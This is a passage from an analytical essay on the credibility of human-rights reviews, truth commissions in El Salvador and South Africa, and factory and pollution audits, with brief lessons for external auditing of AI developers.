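The result for truth commissions is also fragile. Schmidt's data contain only 34 new ones, about one per 74 country-years, so a few cases could change the estimate. Schmidt thinks governments avoided truth commissions to keep evidence hidden. But delegates in the first two rounds of reviews mentioned a "Truth Commission" only six times, compared with 503 mentions of "impunity," so governments may instead have focused on what their critics asked for.

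### Criticism from friends

The designers of the UN's Universal Periodic Review hoped to reduce political bias, but they left governments to judge one another's human rights records. Terman and Voeten (2017), in *The relational politics of shame*, studied 41,066 recommendations from its first 20 sessions. They graded each one by how much it demanded and found that countries were less likely to accept the more demanding ones.

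| What the recommendation contains | Share accepted |
|---|---|
| Praise, or a request for minimal change such as sharing best practices | 96% |
| A request for general action, such as engaging with an issue | 84% |
| A demand that the government change its behavior | 56% |

Terman and Voeten measured friendship between countries mainly by how similarly they voted in the UN General Assembly, but also considered military alliances, arms sales and foreign aid. Friends were more likely to take part in each other's reviews but made milder recommendations. At Tunisia's review in 2008, more than 50 of the 64 states that spoke used their time to congratulate it. Japan, which gave Tunisia aid, called it a model of democracy, and France avoided the subject of torture.

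Criticism from friendly states, when it came, was more successful. A country under review was six percentage points more likely to accept a recommendation from a state whose UN voting was one standard deviation closer to its own, even after Terman and Voeten adjusted for the issue and the severity of the demand. For the most demanding recommendations, the difference was eight points. Countries were also about five points more likely to accept recommendations from their arms suppliers. The results for alliances and aid were less consistent.

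The influence of criticism from friendly governments fits poorly with the theory that a monitor persuades by being neutral. In Calvert's model of biased advice, a friend's objection carries weight because it reveals something about the facts. Terman and Voeten propose a different mechanism, since recommendations rarely expose abuses that nobody knew about. A government expects enemies to attack it and can dismiss what they say. When a friend complains, the government learns that it may lose votes, weapons or protection because of its conduct. A neutral monitor has no such relationship with the government to put at risk.

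Terman and Voeten's study compares friendly states with less friendly ones, not with neutral monitors, so it doesn't show that partial critics are more effective than impartial ones. Countries were also more likely to accept recommendations from states with better human rights records than their own. A critic's own conduct therefore seems to matter too, although Terman and Voeten conclude that strategic ties matter at least as much.

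The study also may not have controlled for every difference between recommendations. It sorted them into only eight issues and three levels of severity, so two demands in the same category could be quite different. Governments have an incentive to recruit friendly states to speak at their reviews, and those states may know in advance which demands the government is willing to accept.

A friend may have a higher share of its demands accepted but fewer accepted in total. If a government accepts 64% of a friend's demands and 56% of another state's, the friend gets fewer accepted when it makes over an eighth fewer demands than the other state.

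Governments also often don't carry out the recommendations they accept, and Terman and Voeten don't claim that the reviews changed how governments treated people. They cite UPR Info, the nonprofit that compiled the data, which calculated that after two and a half years governments had at least partly carried out 48% of accepted recommendations and 19% of the others. Governments presumably accept many recommendations that they already planned to carry out, so acceptance may not have caused the whole gap. Even if it did, eight more acceptances per 100 demands would lead governments to at least partly carry out only about two more.

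How this applies to AI developers depends on what the critic can withhold. METR has close relations with Anthropic but little it could threaten to withhold. A large customer or investor is more like an arms supplier, and its private complaint about a safety failure might have more effect than a public report.

Political favoritism affects the reviews, but *State Human Rights Performance and Recommendations under the Universal Periodic Review* (2019) found that the recommendations countries receive do reflect their human rights performance. A more serious threat may be that countries stop taking part. The United States opted out of its own review in November 2025 (Northeastern University School of Law, *United States Opts Out of Universal Periodic Review*, 2025). Lane (2026) argues that withdrawal and non-cooperation have broken the system's universality. The system's claim to be even-handed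 depends largely on every member facing the same process, so a powerful country's departure makes it easier for others to call the process unfair.

### Backlash

Terman argues in *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2023) that a country's adversaries are quick to condemn its abuses but often provoke a counterproductive response. Condemning an enemy is easy and can be popular at home, whereas condemning a friend puts valuable cooperation at risk. As a result, she told UChicago News, "shaming is most common in situations where it is least likely to be helpful."

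In an essay for Public Seminar, she gives the example of Senator Ted Cruz's 2014 proposal to rename the street outside the Chinese Embassy in Washington after the dissident Liu Xiaobo. Some people in China responded by suggesting that the US Embassy in Beijing should be on "Snowden Street," after the American who leaked secrets about government surveillance. Cruz's proposal had turned the issue of Liu's imprisonment into a contest between the two countries.

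The topic of the criticism may explain some of the backlash. Terman has also found that adversaries are more likely to shame each other on sensitive issues that threaten a regime's status and legitimacy. A government might resist criticism on these issues whoever made it. Separating the effect of the topic from the effect of the source requires the same criticism to come from different sources, which seldom happens naturally but is easy to arrange in a survey experiment.

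Terman's book uses survey experiments, case studies and data on many countries. But Schmidt cites survey experiments by Guess and Coppock whose results are inconsistent with backlash. Schmidt also found no backlash in governments' conduct after UN reviews, though there were individual exceptions, such as Equatorial Guinea, which responded to its review by arresting local LGBT activists. Backlash therefore seems to be a risk in some disputes, particularly between rivals, but not the usual result of monitoring.

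### The missing experiment

A monitor that criticizes both sides of a rivalry might avoid some of this backlash, because a government's supporters could not easily dismiss its report as enemy propaganda. Alternatively, they might resent the comparison, as the students in the Beirut study probably would have. That study could not test this, because every student watched the same broadcasts.

No published experiment appears to have varied whether a report criticizes one side or several while keeping the accusation against the reader's own side the same. In studies of governments, Hafner-Burton counted how many sources criticized a country, and Terman and Voeten examined who criticized it, but neither study measured whether the critic had been equally hard on the country's rivals.

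The experiment would be fairly simple to run. Researchers could show all participants the same accusation against their own government and randomly vary whether the report also included a similar accusation against a rival, a favorable finding about the rival, or nothing about it. They would ask whether participants believed the accusation and, separately, whether they thought their government should change its conduct. They should also ask whether participants thought the monitor was hostile to everyone, since that suspicion could cancel the benefit of criticizing both sides. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 55% in the share of participants who believe the accusation, researchers would need about 1,600 people for each version of the report.

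## Truth commissions that blamed both sides: El Salvador and South Africa

Truth commissions come closer than most monitors to that missing experiment, because one body investigates former enemies under one mandate and publishes its findings on them together. In El Salvador, the United Nations appointed foreigners to investigate a civil war between the government and left-wing guerrillas. In South Africa, a national commission reported on both the white-minority state that had enforced apartheid and the movements that had fought it. Powerful people accused in the reports rejected them, but a later survey suggests that much of the South African public accepted its commission's account.

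### El Salvador's foreign commissioners

El Salvador's war began in 1980 and ended with a peace agreement in January 1992. During the negotiations, the government and the FMLN, a coalition of five guerrilla groups, agreed to create a commission with six months to investigate "serious acts of violence" by both sides. They also promised in advance to carry out its recommendations.

According to the United Nations, the Secretary-General consulted both parties and then chose three commissioners: Belisario Betancur, a former president of Colombia; Reinaldo Figueredo, a former foreign minister of Venezuela; and Thomas Buergenthal, a former president of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights. The Commission on the Truth for El Salvador's *From Madness to Hope* (1993) explains that he chose foreigners to preserve the commission's credibility. Argentina and Chile had not appointed foreigners to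 the commissions they set up after their dictatorships.

El Salvador's truth commission had a mandate to cover both sides, but the peace agreement also asked it to deal with the impunity of army officers, and the commission took this as a reason to pay them particular attention. The army's supporters could have called this bias, but the courts' failure to punish officers was a good reason for the extra attention.

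The law differed slightly for the two sides in El Salvador. The laws of war bound both, but human rights treaties in theory bind only governments. The commission decided that the FMLN had some human rights obligations too, because it had controlled territory and acted as a government there. This let the commission judge killings and torture by much the same rules whoever committed them.

El Salvador's commission graded the evidence for each finding as "overwhelming," "substantial" or "sufficient." "Sufficient" meant that more evidence supported the finding than contradicted it, and the commission made no finding on weaker evidence. It never relied on a single witness to establish a fact, and it applied a stricter test before naming anyone.

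Witnesses feared reprisals from officers, death squads and the FMLN, so the commission promised them secrecy. The accused therefore could not question them, and the report does not cite their testimony. Readers had to trust the commissioners, much as readers of METR's assessment of Anthropic had to trust METR about the redacted evidence. The commission acknowledged that secret evidence is more open to doubt. By grading its findings, it could still show readers how sure it was of each one without endangering witnesses.

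### One standard and unequal findings

The commission registered more than 22,000 complaints. It received over 7,000 of them directly, from about 2,000 sources, and the rest through other organizations. The table compares the share of complaints against each side with the cases listed in the report's contents and with Human Rights Watch's (1994) count of the people named.

| Measure | State forces, their allies and death squads | FMLN |
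|---|---|---|
| Complaints | Almost 85% | About 5% |
| Cases examined | 22 | 9 |
| People named | More than 40 military officers | 11 members |

The percentages describe allegations, not what the commission proved, a distinction that summaries often lose. The United States Institute of Peace's *Truth Commission*, for example, states that the commission itself attributed 85% of the acts of violence to the state on the basis of testimony. The figure for the FMLN is also approximate, since the commission elsewhere counted "more than 800" complaints against it, which would be closer to 4%.

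The commission applied the same standard to both sides and received about 17 times as many complaints against the state as against the FMLN. Some of the FMLN's victims may have been less willing to come forward, especially where it was still powerful. But even if they had been only one-fifth as likely to complain as the state's victims, the state would still have had more than three times as many victims.

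The FMLN accounted for 9 of the 32 cases, a much larger share than it had of the complaints. One case, on murdered judges, was listed separately. Someone who judged the war by the number of cases would therefore think the two sides were much more evenly responsible than the complaints suggest. This is not necessarily false balance, because the commission had to investigate both sides and could examine only a few cases, which it chose partly for how well they represented wider patterns and how much evidence was available. The cases also differ in size. In one, the El Mozote massacre, the army killed about 1,000 people, according to The Tico Times' *Will El Salvador end amnesty?* Readers could use the complaint percentages to correct the impression left by the number of cases.

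The commission blamed senior people on both sides. It found that Colonel René Emilio Ponce, who had since become defense minister, ordered the 1989 murder of the Jesuit priest Ignacio Ellacuría and told his men to leave no witnesses. Soldiers killed Ellacuría, five other priests, their cook and her daughter, using a rifle captured from the FMLN, and left a sign claiming that the FMLN had done it. The commission also found that guerrillas killed mayors, who were civilians and not legitimate targets, on instructions from the FMLN's leadership.

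The El Salvador commission trusted the FMLN too much on one point. It wrote that it would have urged the FMLN above all to give up armed struggle, but that the peace process had already achieved this. Two months later, an FMLN arms cache exploded in Nicaragua. The FMLN's member groups then admitted to more than 114 other caches, although the FMLN had told the UN that it had disarmed.

### Rejection and amnesty

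Critics accused the commission of bias even though its members were foreigners. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that before the report appeared, the far right took out full-page newspaper advertisements questioning Betancur's suitability. A conservative newspaper also campaigned against him and Figueredo. Envío's *El Salvador* describes an unsuccessful government attempt to keep the findings from the public.

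The truth commission published its report on March 15, 1993. Eight days later the army called it "unfair, incomplete, illegal, unethical, partial and disrespectful," according to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights' *Some Remarks on the Truth Commission*. The Supreme Court, whose members the truth commission had told to resign, rejected the conclusions "emphatically."

President Alfredo Cristiani objected that because the report examined only some cases, it would be unjust to punish the people it named while others escaped. He called for a general amnesty, and the legislature passed one on March 20, five days after the report appeared. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights' *Enactment of the Amnesty Law and El Salvador's international commitments* concluded that the law violated El Salvador's treaty obligations. Cristiani was right that the report was incomplete, but the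 government could have investigated more cases instead of ending prosecutions in those already investigated.

The amnesty treated the two sides alike, freeing officers convicted of the Jesuit murders and FMLN members who had killed two wounded American servicemen. The FMLN nevertheless opposed it. This might suggest that the FMLN accepted the commission's findings against its own members, but accepting them was easier for the FMLN than for the army, because the report blamed it less and it had less to fear from trials.

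Buergenthal and his colleagues had supported a pardon for the two officers imprisoned for the Jesuit murders because they thought it unfair to hold these men while their superiors went free. The amnesty released the two officers but also protected their superiors.

### Which recommendations El Salvador carried out

The commission recommended dismissing the named officers who were still serving. Human Rights Watch credits the report with increasing the pressure on Ponce, who offered to resign a few days before publication and left office in July. But another body created by the peace agreement had already called for a purge of 103 officers, and the United States had suspended $11 million in military aid in February because the army was resisting the purge. The report probably hastened departures that others were already demanding. In mid-October, eight officers, two judges and a forensic doctor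 whom the commission had named were still in their posts.

The government had not begun the recommended investigation of death squads by the end of the year. Amnesty International (1994) reported that the Supreme Court's members refused to resign and ruled in April that they had no jurisdiction over a challenge to the amnesty. The amnesty protected judicial officials as well as soldiers. The legislature elected a new court in 1994, when the UN Security Council was still urging full implementation. The legislature also passed some, but not all, of the constitutional changes the commission wanted, according to the Peace Accords Matrix's *Truth or Reconciliation Mechanism*.

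The United States had given El Salvador's government billions of dollars during the war, and the report also led members of Congress to ask for the US government's files on the commission's cases. In November 1993, the Clinton administration released more than 12,000 documents, which showed that American officials had known much more about the death squads than they had admitted. The amnesty was still in force in December 2012, when the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ordered El Salvador to reverse it.

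El Salvador's experience fits Murdie and Davis's finding that criticism works better with outside pressure. The government had promised to obey the commission, but it went furthest on the purge, where American money was also at stake. It also acted quickly on the amnesty, although the commission had not asked for one.

### South Africa's accused go to court

Unlike El Salvador's commission, South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission could grant amnesty to individuals who fully disclosed their crimes, which gave people on every side a reason to confess. Archbishop Desmond Tutu, a prominent opponent of apartheid, chaired it. All 17 commissioners faced suspicion from the start, and The Irish Times' *Conflict at launch of report which aims to reconcile* reported complaints that they favored black nationalists or disliked Afrikaners, the white group that had dominated the apartheid government.

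The African National Congress (ANC) had led the fight against apartheid and now governed the country, but the commission still held it responsible for bombing restaurants and other public buildings, laying landmines, killing suspected spies, and torturing and killing some of its own members abroad. Much of the evidence came from the ANC's own inquiries and from its members' applications for amnesty. This made the findings harder to dismiss, because the ANC had no reason to invent crimes by its own side.

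The law required the commission to warn anyone it planned to criticize. It notified the ANC and about 400 other people and organizations, and 15 persuaded the commission to drop references to them, according to the Los Angeles Times (1998). The two most prominent objectors went to court in the last week of October 1998, just before the report was due.

The ANC asked the court to block the findings against it until the commission had considered its response. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission's *TRC Final Report* says the response was due on September 8 and the commission extended the deadline to October 5. The ANC delivered it on October 19, ten days before publication. The ANC complained that it had sought a meeting since September and had never had a proper chance to reply. The court dismissed its application with costs on the morning of October 29, and the report came out that day.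 The court ruled only on whether the commission had followed a lawful procedure, so the judgment did not establish that the findings were true.

F. W. de Klerk, the last president under apartheid, succeeded in keeping a finding against him out of the report. Barrell (1998) reported in *What FW did not want you to see* that the commission planned to call him "an accessory to gross human rights violations" for his silence about crimes he allegedly knew his officials had committed. De Klerk sued on October 26, alleging bias among other things. The commission blacked out the passage because its lawyers feared that an injunction would stop the whole report.

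Human Rights Watch's *HRW Welcomes Release of South African Truth Report* (1998) criticized both the ANC's lawsuit and the decision to remove the passage about de Klerk. His section filled half a page, whereas the material on the ANC ran through at least three volumes, so the difference in outcome doesn't show that the commission favored him. De Klerk later accepted a finding that he had failed to fully disclose what he knew about the police bombing of Khotso House in Johannesburg, but the full commission never considered that finding, and it never became a court order.

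Complaints from both sides are weak evidence of balance, as the hostile media effect suggests, but some supporters treated the two lawsuits as proof of the commission's fairness. In The Christian Science Monitor's *S. Africa's Truth Report*, the director of Lawyers for Human Rights said opposition from both parties indicated the report was "probably very balanced."

### The same rules for enforcers and opponents of apartheid

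The ANC also objected to the commission's whole approach, arguing that its fight against apartheid was justified morally and under international law. It accused the commission of "criminalizing the struggle." The commission answered that its mandate required it to investigate human rights violations by all sides, and that it had taken account of the ANC's position as a liberation movement.

These positions are easier to reconcile than the lawsuit suggests. As in the dispute over Amnesty's statement on Ukraine, a side with a just cause can still fight unlawfully. The ANC could have been right to take up arms against apartheid and still wrong to bomb a restaurant. The commission's findings mostly concerned deaths and injuries among unarmed civilians, and the ANC had itself admitted that poor intelligence, faulty equipment and undisciplined members had caused some of them. The ANC had also tortured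 its own members, which was even harder to defend as part of the struggle.

But applying one standard to individual acts can give a misleading picture of a conflict. South Africa's commission concentrated on gross violations such as killing and torture, whereas much of the harm of apartheid came from ordinary laws that controlled where black people could live and work. The ANC had done nothing comparable. A reader who compared only the gross violations on each side would underestimate how unequal their conduct was. The best solution is to describe the whole system prominently, not to leave out the ANC's victims.

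De Klerk objected that the commissioners were biased against him. The Independent reported his view that the commission had "failed lamentably" to establish the truth, that killings and torture by the security forces were the work of rogue individuals, and that apartheid was not a crime against humanity. If he was right about the rogue individuals, the state and the ANC had a similar problem with undisciplined members, so his account makes the two sides look more alike than the commission's did.

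Thabo Mbeki, the ANC leader who was about to succeed Nelson Mandela as president, called the report "wrong, very wrong," but many ANC supporters phoned radio stations to criticize the attempt to stop it.

### What South Africans believed

The political scientist James Gibson later surveyed more than 3,700 South Africans about the commission and the past. According to ICPSR's *Survey of Truth and Reconciliation in South Africa, 2000-2001*, the sample covered nearly all relevant parts of the population, with at least 250 people from most of the major racial, ethnic and language groups. A sample of 250 can estimate a percentage to within about six points.

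Gibson measured how far respondents accepted the commission's account of the past and how reconciled they were to people of other races. The survey also covered their views on human rights and on the commission's work, including amnesty and compensation for victims. In one question, which Gibson describes in *Apartheid's Legacy*, respondents chose which of eleven terms best fit their own role under apartheid.

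In *Does Truth Lead to Reconciliation?*, Gibson (2004) tested the commission's underlying assumption that knowing the truth about the past would make people more tolerant. He found that people who accepted the commission's account tended to be more reconciled. Acceptance was fairly widespread among all races, but in *Truth*, Gibson and Macdonald found "pervasive" racial differences in attitudes toward the commission and reconciliation.

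The link between acceptance and reconciliation was more than twice as strong among white respondents (0.53) as among black African respondents (0.23). One possible reason is that the commission's account of apartheid confirmed what many Africans already knew from experience, so accepting it revealed little about their attitudes toward white people. Accepting it could mean a larger change of mind for a white South African brought up to defend apartheid.

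Gibson, of Washington University in St. Louis, concluded that truth had contributed to reconciliation. He went further in *Overcoming Apartheid* (2004), writing that without the process the prospects for a reconciled, democratic South Africa "would have been greatly diminished." A survey taken at one time can't establish either claim. People who already got along with other races may have been more willing to believe the commission, in which case reconciliation led to belief in the commission rather than the reverse.

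Something else could also have caused both acceptance of the commission's account and reconciliation. Suppose that neither attitude affects the other, and that half the population has regular contact with other races. In that half, 80% accept the account and 80% are reconciled. In the other half, both figures are 40%. Overall, 67% of those who accept the account would be reconciled, compared with 50% of those who reject it. Contact is a realistic example, because most African respondents had no contact with white people at work. Gibson examined contact in his analysis, but no survey can measure every such influence.

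The survey also measured people's beliefs more than two years after the report appeared, not how much the report had changed them. Many may have reached the same view from their own experience or televised hearings. Interviewing the same people before and after publication would have given better evidence of the commission's credibility.

Gibson's results are consistent with the idea that blaming all sides helps. White South Africans may find it easier to admit what the state did if the report also recognizes the ANC's victims. ANC supporters who accept that their side did wrong may become more willing to live with former enemies. But the survey can't separate this effect from the effect of telling the truth about apartheid, because all the respondents lived in a country whose commission had blamed both sides.

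## Factory audits: who pays the auditor and who sees the result

Factory audits are easier to study than truth commissions. Researchers can't assign commissions to countries at random, so it's hard to separate a commission's effects from everything else a country goes through. In Gujarat, India, however, economists changed who chose and paid the auditors at a random half of several hundred industrial plants, then measured whether the auditors reported more truthfully and whether the plants polluted less.

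### The market for lenient auditors

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an audit system that Gujarat's High Court created in 1996. Every year, plants with high pollution potential had to hire an auditor, who visited three times, measured pollutants in the plant's air and water, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. The rules sensibly barred audit firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the regulator withdraw an auditor's certificate for inaccurate reports.

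But the plants still chose and paid their auditors. They reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. A reputation for leniency also helped an auditor win business. The regulator thought the reports so inaccurate that it gave them little more than a formal review. Industry then sued to abolish the audits because the regulator wasn't following up on them, but the suit failed.

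To find out how inaccurate the auditors' reports were, Duflo and colleagues paid for back-checks, in which independent engineering colleges repeated the auditors' measurements. Ordinary auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates in boiler smoke, but the back-checks found that 59% did. The auditors also reported that 73% of plants were just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, while the back-checks found only 19% in that range.

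Auditors seem to have made up readings just under the limit, which showed compliance without being conspicuously good. If the plants had really been cleaning up only as much as the law requires, the back-checks would have clustered just under the limit too, and they did not.

### What the experiment changed

The experiment covered 473 plants, most of them textile factories, in the regions around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half stayed in the ordinary system. For the others, four things changed:

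1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever it reported.
3. Engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Auditors knew about the 20% chance but not which readings the colleges would check.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

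The table compares the two groups near the end of the second year. Its first three rows cover eight air and water pollutants and combine the study's estimates.

| Measure | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors reported as within the limit | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |
| Particulate readings that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
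| Particulate readings just below the limit according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |

The reform reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Assuming auditors never reported a compliant reading as a violation, about a third of passes were false in the ordinary system and about one in twelve under the reform. Some dishonesty evidently remained, because assigned auditors still reported too many particulate readings just below the limit.

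In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked in both groups. These firms reported more pollution at plants in the reformed system than at plants that had hired them directly, so better auditors alone do not explain the reform's effect.

### Why the dirtiest plants cleaned up

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed system than at plants in the ordinary group. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the ordinary group contributed to the result. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11, though they had other evidence that the extreme readings were genuine.

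The reduction came almost entirely from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. When its own inspectors found a plant slightly over the limit, fewer than 10% of the regulator's responses were severe, such as threatening closure or cutting off electricity. For plants at more than ten times the limit, over 70% were. A plant truthfully reported as slightly over the limit was unlikely to be punished severely, so it had little reason to spend money on getting under it.

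Better audits therefore changed conduct where a credible report was likely to lead to a heavy penalty. Fear of public embarrassment probably contributed little to the change, because auditors sent their reports to the plant and the regulator.

About 30% of plants in each group submitted no audit in a typical year, and the reform did not significantly change that. Some evidence suggests that the non-submitters in the ordinary group included especially dirty plants. Even an honest auditor can't correct for missing audits, just as METR's readers couldn't correct for a company that silently left its pilot.

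### Which parts of the reform mattered

Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, fixed fees and back-checks together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They had too few plants to test each part separately, and they argue that the parts depend on one another. With a fixed fee but no random assignment, plants could still choose a lenient auditor. Without back-checks, a randomly assigned auditor could take a bribe or skip the measurements.

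Accuracy pay began a year after the other reforms, so its effect can be partly separated from theirs. Reported pollution had been falling at plants in the reformed system, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the new pay started. The ordinary group showed no such jump. This suggests that paying for accuracy had a separate effect, but the evidence is weaker than a randomized comparison because something else could have changed for the reformed group at the same time.

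The evidence on back-checks is more tentative. Late in the experiment, the colleges began checking some plants in the ordinary system without telling the auditors in advance. Audit firms with a recently checked client then reported more accurately at ordinary plants, perhaps because they realized those might be checked too.

The reformed audits became more credible even though nobody tried to spread the blame evenly. In the worked example at the start, readers had to infer an auditor's honesty from its pattern of verdicts. In Gujarat, the regulator could have compared the auditor's readings with back-checks taken by someone else. An assigned auditor could therefore fail every plant it visited and still be believable if the back-checks agreed.

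Frontier AI developers mostly choose which outsiders examine them, as Gujarat's plants did. METR refuses payment, but developers still choose their examiners. State audit laws for AI could recreate Gujarat's ordinary system if they require audits but let developers choose and pay the auditors. Assigning auditors at random would require a good supply of them. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, and far fewer organizations can evaluate a frontier model.

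Duflo and colleagues estimated, very roughly, that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. They also warned that the results might weaken over time, for example if back-checkers began to collude with auditors.

### What auditors record in supplier factories

Clothing, toy and electronics brands also send auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers. In 2012, a fire at a factory in Pakistan killed hundreds of workers, some trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows. Weeks earlier, auditors had certified that the factory met a respected standard for working conditions.

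*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) looks for features of an audit that predict how many violations the auditors record. It uses 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all done by one large auditing company between 2004 and 2009. The auditors checked for problems such as child labor, excessive hours and blocked exits, and recorded an average of 6.5 violations per audit.

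| Feature of the audit | Violations recorded |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent paid, instead of the brand | 8% fewer |
| A team member had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The team was all-female, compared with all-male | 6% more |
| The team was mixed, compared with all-male | 7% more |
| The team's best-trained member had taken one more company course | 2% more |

More experienced audit teams also recorded more violations, though the increase shrank with each additional year. Neither graduate degrees nor unannounced visits made a detectable difference.

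These are correlations, because nobody assigned the teams or the payers at random. Short and colleagues compared audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories can't explain the results. According to the company's managers, language skills and availability largely determined which auditors went to which factory. But conditions at a factory may change between audits, and a brand might start paying for audits because it had heard of new problems there.

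The study also had no back-checks, so a team that recorded more violations might have been more accurate or only stricter about trivial ones. The Gujarat experiment gives some reason to think that auditors paid by factories are too lenient, but it provides much less evidence about the effects of training or gender. Short and colleagues suggest that women may search more thoroughly or follow the rules more strictly. Auditors also told them that factory workers, who are mostly women, talk more openly to other women.

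Each difference is small, but together they could mislead someone who compares factories' violation totals. Suppose two factories are in identical condition, and a team of men and women who are new to the first factory, paid by the brand, records 10 violations there. If the differences combine as the study's model assumes, an all-male team that is paid by the factory and includes a returning auditor would record about 8 at the second.

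The result for returning auditors suggests that AI developers' evaluators should rotate, but embedded evaluators need time to understand a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues make a similar point about financial auditors, who may need several years with a client to learn its books. A 4% drop in recorded problems might be acceptable in exchange for that knowledge, especially if a second team occasionally checked the first one's work.

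### A binding contract among rival brands

In April 2013, the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Unions and campaigners had already been asking clothing companies to sign a binding safety agreement, but only two had signed, according to the advocacy group Partners for Dignity & Rights (2020). One was PVH, the owner of Calvin Klein and Tommy Hilfiger, which signed under public pressure after an ABC News story about its supply chain. Gap did not want binding commitments, so it refused to sign and chose to run its own program. The Clean Clothes Campaign, another advocacy group, criticized that program as company-controlled monitoring without transparency.

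After the collapse, campaigners concentrated on H&M and then on several of its competitors. Targeting individual brands helped create a system in which brands acted together. According to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*, 40 brands and retailers signed at first, and 220 had signed by July 2015.

The contract, the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013), put a single chief inspector in charge of inspections at all the signatories' suppliers. The inspector could not also work for a brand, a union or a factory. A committee appointed and paid the inspector. It had equal numbers of brand and union representatives and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization, and it could not interfere with the timing of inspections or the publication of reports without clear evidence of wrongdoing or incompetence. Each brand paid for the program in proportion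 to how much clothing it made in Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year.

The Accord gave each inspection report to factory managers, worker representatives and brands within two weeks, and to the public within six. It also published a list of all the suppliers but kept secret which brands bought from which factories, so readers could not link a safety failure, such as missing fire doors, to the brands the factory supplied.

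Besides inspecting factories and publishing the results, the Accord required each brand to make its suppliers carry out repairs by fixed deadlines. If a factory refused, the brand had to warn it and eventually stop buying from it. Brands also had to agree on prices or other support, such as loans, that made the repairs affordable.

Acting together gave the brands more power over a factory than any of them had alone. Suppose a factory expects to earn $40,000 from each of five brands and needs a $100,000 sprinkler system. The factory would lose less by letting one brand leave than by installing the sprinklers, but if all five threaten to leave, it stands to lose $200,000 and has good reason to pay for them.

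### Repairs and arbitration

The program continues under later agreements, and the RMG Sustainability Council now carries out the inspections. Its *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026) covers 1,773 factories. By June 30, 2026, inspectors had found 156,325 hazards and verified repairs to 81% of them. The figure is 88% if it includes repairs that factories had reported but inspectors had not yet checked. Verified rates for the fire, electrical and structural items that the council lists separately ranged from 52% to 92%.

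These rates are hard to compare with earlier ones. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh*, an undated summary of an early Accord report, also gives a rate of 81%, but that figure included repairs that inspectors had not verified. At that point, only 107 factories had finished every repair from their first inspection. The online reference article *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* puts progress on the original hazards at 90% by September 2019. The program changed its method of calculation in January 2026, and more than a third of the hazards in the new total were found in follow-up inspections, so the lower rate in 2026 doesn't mean that factories became less safe.

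Gap and several other North American companies had set up a separate program in 2013, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. In its final annual report, the Alliance claimed that its factories had completed 93% of repairs, according to Just Style, a clothing industry news site. Labor groups had complained that the Alliance was less strict than the Accord and did not legally bind companies to pay for improvements. If they were right, the Alliance's result might suggest that factories will make repairs without a contract as strong as the Accord's. But each program reported on its own success, and the two may not have counted the same things when calculating their rates.

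A Bangladeshi government initiative inspected 1,549 factories outside the Accord and the Alliance. Just Style, citing an official report for 2020–21, reports that the 793 still active had completed only 48% of their repairs. This is only rough evidence that the Accord and the Alliance were effective, because factories that supply large Western brands may have more money for repairs and had more to lose by refusing. The repair rates can't show how many hazards would have remained without the Accord unless the factories compared are otherwise similar.

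The Accord's legal force mattered in at least two disputes. In 2016, the union federations IndustriALL and UNI began arbitration against two brands. According to IndustriALL, the cases were about whether the brands had made suppliers complete repairs on time and had helped make those repairs affordable. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018) records that the tribunal accepted jurisdiction in September 2017 and ordered that the brands' identities remain confidential. Both brands settled before the hearing planned for March 2018.

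IndustriALL reported that one of the two brands agreed to pay $2 million toward repairs at more than 150 factories, an average of at most about $13,000 per factory, and another $300,000 to a fund that supports workers in supply chains. Both brands settled after the tribunal had promised them anonymity, so fear of being publicly named is unlikely to have been the main reason. The risk of losing a binding case probably mattered more.

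### Publishing reports on every factory

A factory owner who lets an inspector publish a list of hazards may lose orders to a competitor that nobody has inspected. The Accord reduced this risk by covering all the signatories' suppliers. When hundreds of factories have reports full of faulty wiring and blocked exits, a buyer learns little from seeing the same problems at one more. This coverage also protected the brands, since none had to admit that its own suppliers were unusually dangerous.

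The protection was incomplete at first, because inspectors had up to two years to visit every factory, and factories visited early would have bad reports before their competitors did. But during those two years, brands had to maintain their orders from their main suppliers, as long as the business remained viable and the factories met the program's requirements. The signatories also promised to seek an arrangement that would keep cooperating factories from being harmed by the publicity. The system did not cover factories that supplied only other companies.

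The Accord did single out factories that failed to make repairs. Its chief inspector could publicly name any that moved too slowly, and the program published a list of noncompliant suppliers, according to Just Style. A factory with a long list of hazards could therefore avoid special criticism if it was fixing them. An AI auditor could similarly publish every developer's faults together and later name the developers that had not corrected theirs.

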